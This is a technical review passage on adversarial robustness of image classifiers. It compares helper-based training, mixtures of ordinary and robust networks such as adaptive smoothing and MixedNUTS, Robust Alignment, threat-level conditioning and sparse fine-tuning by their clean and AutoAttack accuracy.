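Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2021 that adversarial training creates too much *margin*, the distance between an image and the decision boundary. The network has to resist changes of up to 8/255, but in some directions training pushes the boundary much farther away, which can put images of other classes on the wrong side.

Helper-based adversarial training adds a deliberately mislabelled example for each training image. It doubles the change that the attack found and gives the resulting image the class that an ordinary network assigns to the attacked image, which is usually wrong. The network learns to keep its answer for changes within the attack's size limit and to switch at twice that distance.

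The best-known helper-based network, a WRN-34-10 trained with extra real images, has 91.47% clean accuracy and 62.83% AutoAttack accuracy. RobustBench lists no other network with the same architecture and training data, but two smaller helper-based networks can be compared with Rebuffi and colleagues' networks, which have the same architectures and were also trained with a million generated images.

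| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 83.53% | 56.66% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Helper-based | 86.86% | 57.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| WRN-28-10 | Helper-based | 88.16% | 60.97% |

Helper-based training gives higher clean and robust accuracy in each pair. Most of the gain is in clean accuracy, which rises by 3.3 points on the smaller network and 0.8 on the larger. The two groups may have used different training settings, so the helper examples may not account for the whole gain.

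On CIFAR-100, the method looks more like a trade of robustness for clean accuracy. In their work on Robust Alignment, Wang and colleagues list a helper-based ResNet-18 with 59.19% clean and 23.75% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for their own plain adversarial training. These figures also come from separate training runs with different code.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

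A different approach leaves both kinds of network as they are and combines their outputs. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, averaged the two networks' probabilities:

p_mix = (1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_robust

where α is the weight given to the robust network. The ordinary network has almost no accuracy under attack, so it may seem that including it must destroy the mixture's robustness. Whether it does depends on how confident the robust network is. The table gives the average lead of the most likely class over the second most likely, for two ResNet-18s.

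| Network | Correct, clean image | Wrong, clean image | Correct, under AutoAttack | Wrong, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.982 | 0.698 | no correct answers | 0.986 |
| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.774 | 0.553 |

The robust network is much more confident when it correctly classifies an attacked image than when it misclassifies a clean one. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and α is 0.6.

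- On a clean image, the ordinary network outputs (0.98, 0.02), and the robust one wrongly outputs (0.30, 0.70). The mixture gives the correct class 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.57, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake.
- On an attacked image, the ordinary network outputs (0, 1), and the robust one outputs (0.88, 0.12). The mixture gives the correct class 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53, so the robust network prevails.

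The ordinary network can reduce the correct class's lead by at most 1 − α. If the robust network's lead is at least (1 − α)/α under every permitted change, no attack can change the mixture's answer. With α at 0.6, the required lead is 0.67. This guarantee requires α to be at least 0.5 and the mixture to use probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Logits are unbounded, so an attacked ordinary network could outweigh any lead.

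Bai and colleagues compared a fixed mixture of two WRN-34-10 networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained with TRADES at β = 6, against single TRADES networks trained at β = 0.1 and 0.3. Under 20-step PGD, the mixture was clearly more robust than the single networks at similar clean accuracy. At one setting of the mixing weight α, it had about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Changing α requires no retraining, whereas each new β requires training a new network.

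### Adaptive smoothing

A fixed α is a compromise, because the ordinary network is more accurate on clean images and the robust one is usually more accurate on attacked images. *Adaptive smoothing* therefore adds a mixing network that sets α for each image. This network takes internal features from both classifiers as input and is trained on clean and attacked images while the classifiers stay frozen.

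Bai and colleagues proved that some choice of α for each image makes the mixture right whenever either classifier is right. But the α in the proof depends on knowing the correct class, so the theorem doesn't show how well a trained mixing network can do.

### MixedNUTS

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, returned to a fixed α and changed the networks' confidence instead. They give the ordinary network's preferred class a probability of 1 and every other class zero. This hardly affects the ordinary network's confidence under attack, which is already close to 1, but raises its confidence on clean images. The mixture then uses the robust network's answer only if the robust network rates that class more than (1 − α)/α higher in probability than the ordinary network's choice. Otherwise it uses the ordinary network's answer.

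The rule works best if the robust network's top class leads by a wide margin when the prediction is right and a narrow one when it is wrong. To widen this difference, MixedNUTS rescales the robust network's logits for each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, shifts them and pushes low values towards zero, and then raises the results to a power. This makes large logits grow relative to small ones, so the network's confidence rises when one class is clearly ahead and falls when the top two are close.

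The transformation has an adjustable shift, power and scale. To choose them, Bai's group attacked the robust network once on a small set of images and recorded its logits. They then tried 512 combinations, which took less than ten seconds on a laptop. For each combination, they set α so that the robust network kept a sufficient lead on 98.5% of the attacked images it classified correctly. They chose the combination that gave the network a lead that large on the fewest misclassified clean images.

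### What the mixtures gain and lose

Both mixtures exchange robust accuracy for clean accuracy. The table uses the best known robust accuracy at 8/255 from RobustBench.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 alone | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Compared with the WRN-70-16, adaptive smoothing gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS gains 1.9 and loses 1.0. MixedNUTS loses 1.4 points of robust accuracy when compared with its own robust half, the slightly stronger RaWideResNet. RobustBench lists that half as a WRN-70-16, but the changes in error that Bai and colleagues report match only the RaWideResNet's figures.

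MixedNUTS loses about 0.7 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains, while lowering β in TRADES from 6 to 1 loses about two. By the same break-even calculation used for robust and ordinary networks, MixedNUTS makes fewer mistakes than its robust network alone as long as attackers alter less than about 59% of images. For adaptive smoothing, the threshold is about 43%.

The mixtures are larger than the robust networks they are compared with, and they use more training data. A mixture runs two networks on every image, and adaptive smoothing runs a third. Bai's group reports that MixedNUTS needs at least 24.79% more computation than the robust network alone. The ordinary network in the mixture is a ResNet-152 trained with extra data that the robust network didn't have. To check whether size explained the gain, the group trained a larger TRADES network to match the size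 of a mixture of two WRN-34-10s. It did no better than the usual TRADES network, but the group hadn't tuned its training for the larger size.

Mixing helps more on CIFAR-100, where robust networks lose more clean accuracy. MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy there by 7.86 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87. Adaptive smoothing with the same two classifiers raised clean accuracy by 9.99 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.95.

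### Attacks on the mixtures

A mixture can interfere with an attack in ways that a single network can't. In MixedNUTS, the ordinary network's output jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. Bai and colleagues built a version of AutoAttack that works around this. Robust accuracy was 69.71% under their version and 70.08% under the standard one.

The margin guarantee is a further reason to trust this figure. The group chose settings to preserve 98.5% of the robust half's 71.07% accuracy under attack, or 70.0%, and the measured accuracy is only slightly lower. A small shortfall is unsurprising because the group estimated the leads by attacking the robust network before transforming it. The figure is about as reliable as the AutoAttack result for the robust half alone.

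The robustness of adaptive smoothing is less certain. If an attacker can make the mixing network output a low α, the prediction comes from the ordinary network, which has no robustness. The mixing network's design is also based on an attack detector that other researchers had defeated by attacking it and the classifier together.

Bai and colleagues took this seriously and considered four attacks:

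- PGD without access to the mixing network's gradient
- PGD with full access
- AutoAttack with full access
- AutoAttack with an added attack that tries to lower α

They trained the mixing network on varied attacks, including some designed to lower α, but left out FAB and Square Attack to save time. The mixture still kept most of its robustness against the full AutoAttack. They concluded that it resists the kinds of attack on which the mixing network was trained. The mixing network might still fail to recognise a new attack. Setting a minimum value for α would restore the margin guarantee, but would probably lose some of the clean accuracy gained.

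### Robust Alignment

Three proposals from 2026 return to using a single network. The first, Robust Alignment, appeared in April. Its training method, RAAT, weakens the attack on images close to the decision boundary, where full strength adds little robustness. It also adds a penalty that compares two randomly altered copies of each image, such as different crops:

loss( f(λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′), λf(x₁) + (1 − λ)f(x₂) )

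Here x₁ and x₂ are the two copies, x₁′ and x₂′ are their attacked versions, f is the network's prediction, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The network's prediction for a blend of the attacked copies should match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones. Wang and colleagues want predictions to change gradually as an image changes, as long as the final answer stays the same.

The table gives averages over three runs, with AutoAttack at 8/255. Cons-AT is an earlier method that also attacks two copies of each image and penalises differences between the predictions.

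| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-28-10, clean | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 86.90% | 50.83% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% | 87.54% | 51.76% |

On the ResNet-18, RAAT improves both accuracies over plain adversarial training, by 0.8 and 1.2 points. On the WRN-28-10, it adds 0.8 points of robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Its gains over Cons-AT on the ResNet-18 are only 0.3 and 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. When Wang's group added RAAT to ReBAT, one of the stronger remedies for robust overfitting, a PreAct ResNet-18 rose from 82.09% to 82.76% clean accuracy and from 50.72% to 51.65% under AutoAttack.

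### Training over several perturbation limits

A network trained at 8/255 has lower clean accuracy even when nobody is attacking it. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, September 2026) proposes a network with a setting for the expected perturbation limit. An added module converts this setting into a scale and a shift for each of the network's channels. Training draws the limit at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with 0 the most common. In a ResNet-18, the module adds 4.6% to the number of weights and less than 0.1% to the computation.

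With the setting at 0, the ResNet-18 had 93.85% clean accuracy and 11.68% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. With the setting at 8/255, it had 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% under the same attack. Plain adversarial training gave 84.07% and 43.10%. A user can get both 93.85% and 45.16% only by knowing in advance whether an attack is coming, because each figure needs a different setting.

That would still improve both measures if the PGD results were reliable, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 the network scores 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for plain adversarial training. With a WRN-28-10, the scores are 24.47% and 37.51%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or beats the specialised ones under all three attacks they tried. The method gains clean accuracy by losing robust accuracy, and the 20-point difference between PGD and AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 may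 be a sign of masked gradients.

### Sparse fine-tuning

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) tried to change as little of an ordinary network as possible. They took vision transformers that already classified images well, ran one epoch of adversarial training, and recorded the size of each weight's gradient. In ViT-B, the larger model, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Their method, SAFT, then trains only the 5% of weights with the largest gradients and freezes the rest.

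Setting the top 5% of weights to zero in a fully trained robust ViT-B cut its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Removing the top 5% also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so those weights affect more than robustness.

| Network and loss | Full training, clean / AutoAttack | SAFT, clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, plain | 85.04% / 41.16% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
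| ViT-B, TRADES | 86.24% / 41.38% | 87.00% / 41.04% |
| ViT-B, MART | 75.91% / 44.73% | 70.68% / 40.50% |
| ViT-S, plain | 83.09% / 40.53% | 78.13% / 38.47% |

In one of the first two rows, SAFT raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, and in the other it does the reverse. In the remaining two rows, it lowers both. Freezing most of an accurate network therefore doesn't reliably preserve its clean accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang acknowledge that the trade-off remains. The practical benefit of SAFT is lower memory use, which fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB for ViT-B, with no change in training time.

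### How averages can hide an exchange

Some studies rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy. In the Robust Alignment comparison, combining RAAT and ReBAT gives the highest mean, 67.2%, just ahead of learned smoothing at 66.9%. But compared with learned smoothing, the combination has 1.8 points more AutoAttack accuracy and 1.3 points less clean accuracy, so its higher mean comes from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

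An average over several perturbation limits can hide a larger loss of robustness at one of them. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, with its setting matched to each test, averages 66.4% under AutoAttack over their five limits, compared with 63.0% for the one trained only at 8/255. At 8/255, however, the first network is six points less robust.

Wang and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, 2CR/(C + R), where C is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy. The harmonic mean gives more weight to improvements in the lower of the two accuracies. The two means can rank models differently. MixedNUTS has a higher ordinary mean than the robust classifier it contains (82.5% against 82.2%) but a lower harmonic mean (80.5% against 80.7%). The ordinary mean is the accuracy a model would have if attackers altered exactly half of all images, which few users have reason to expect.
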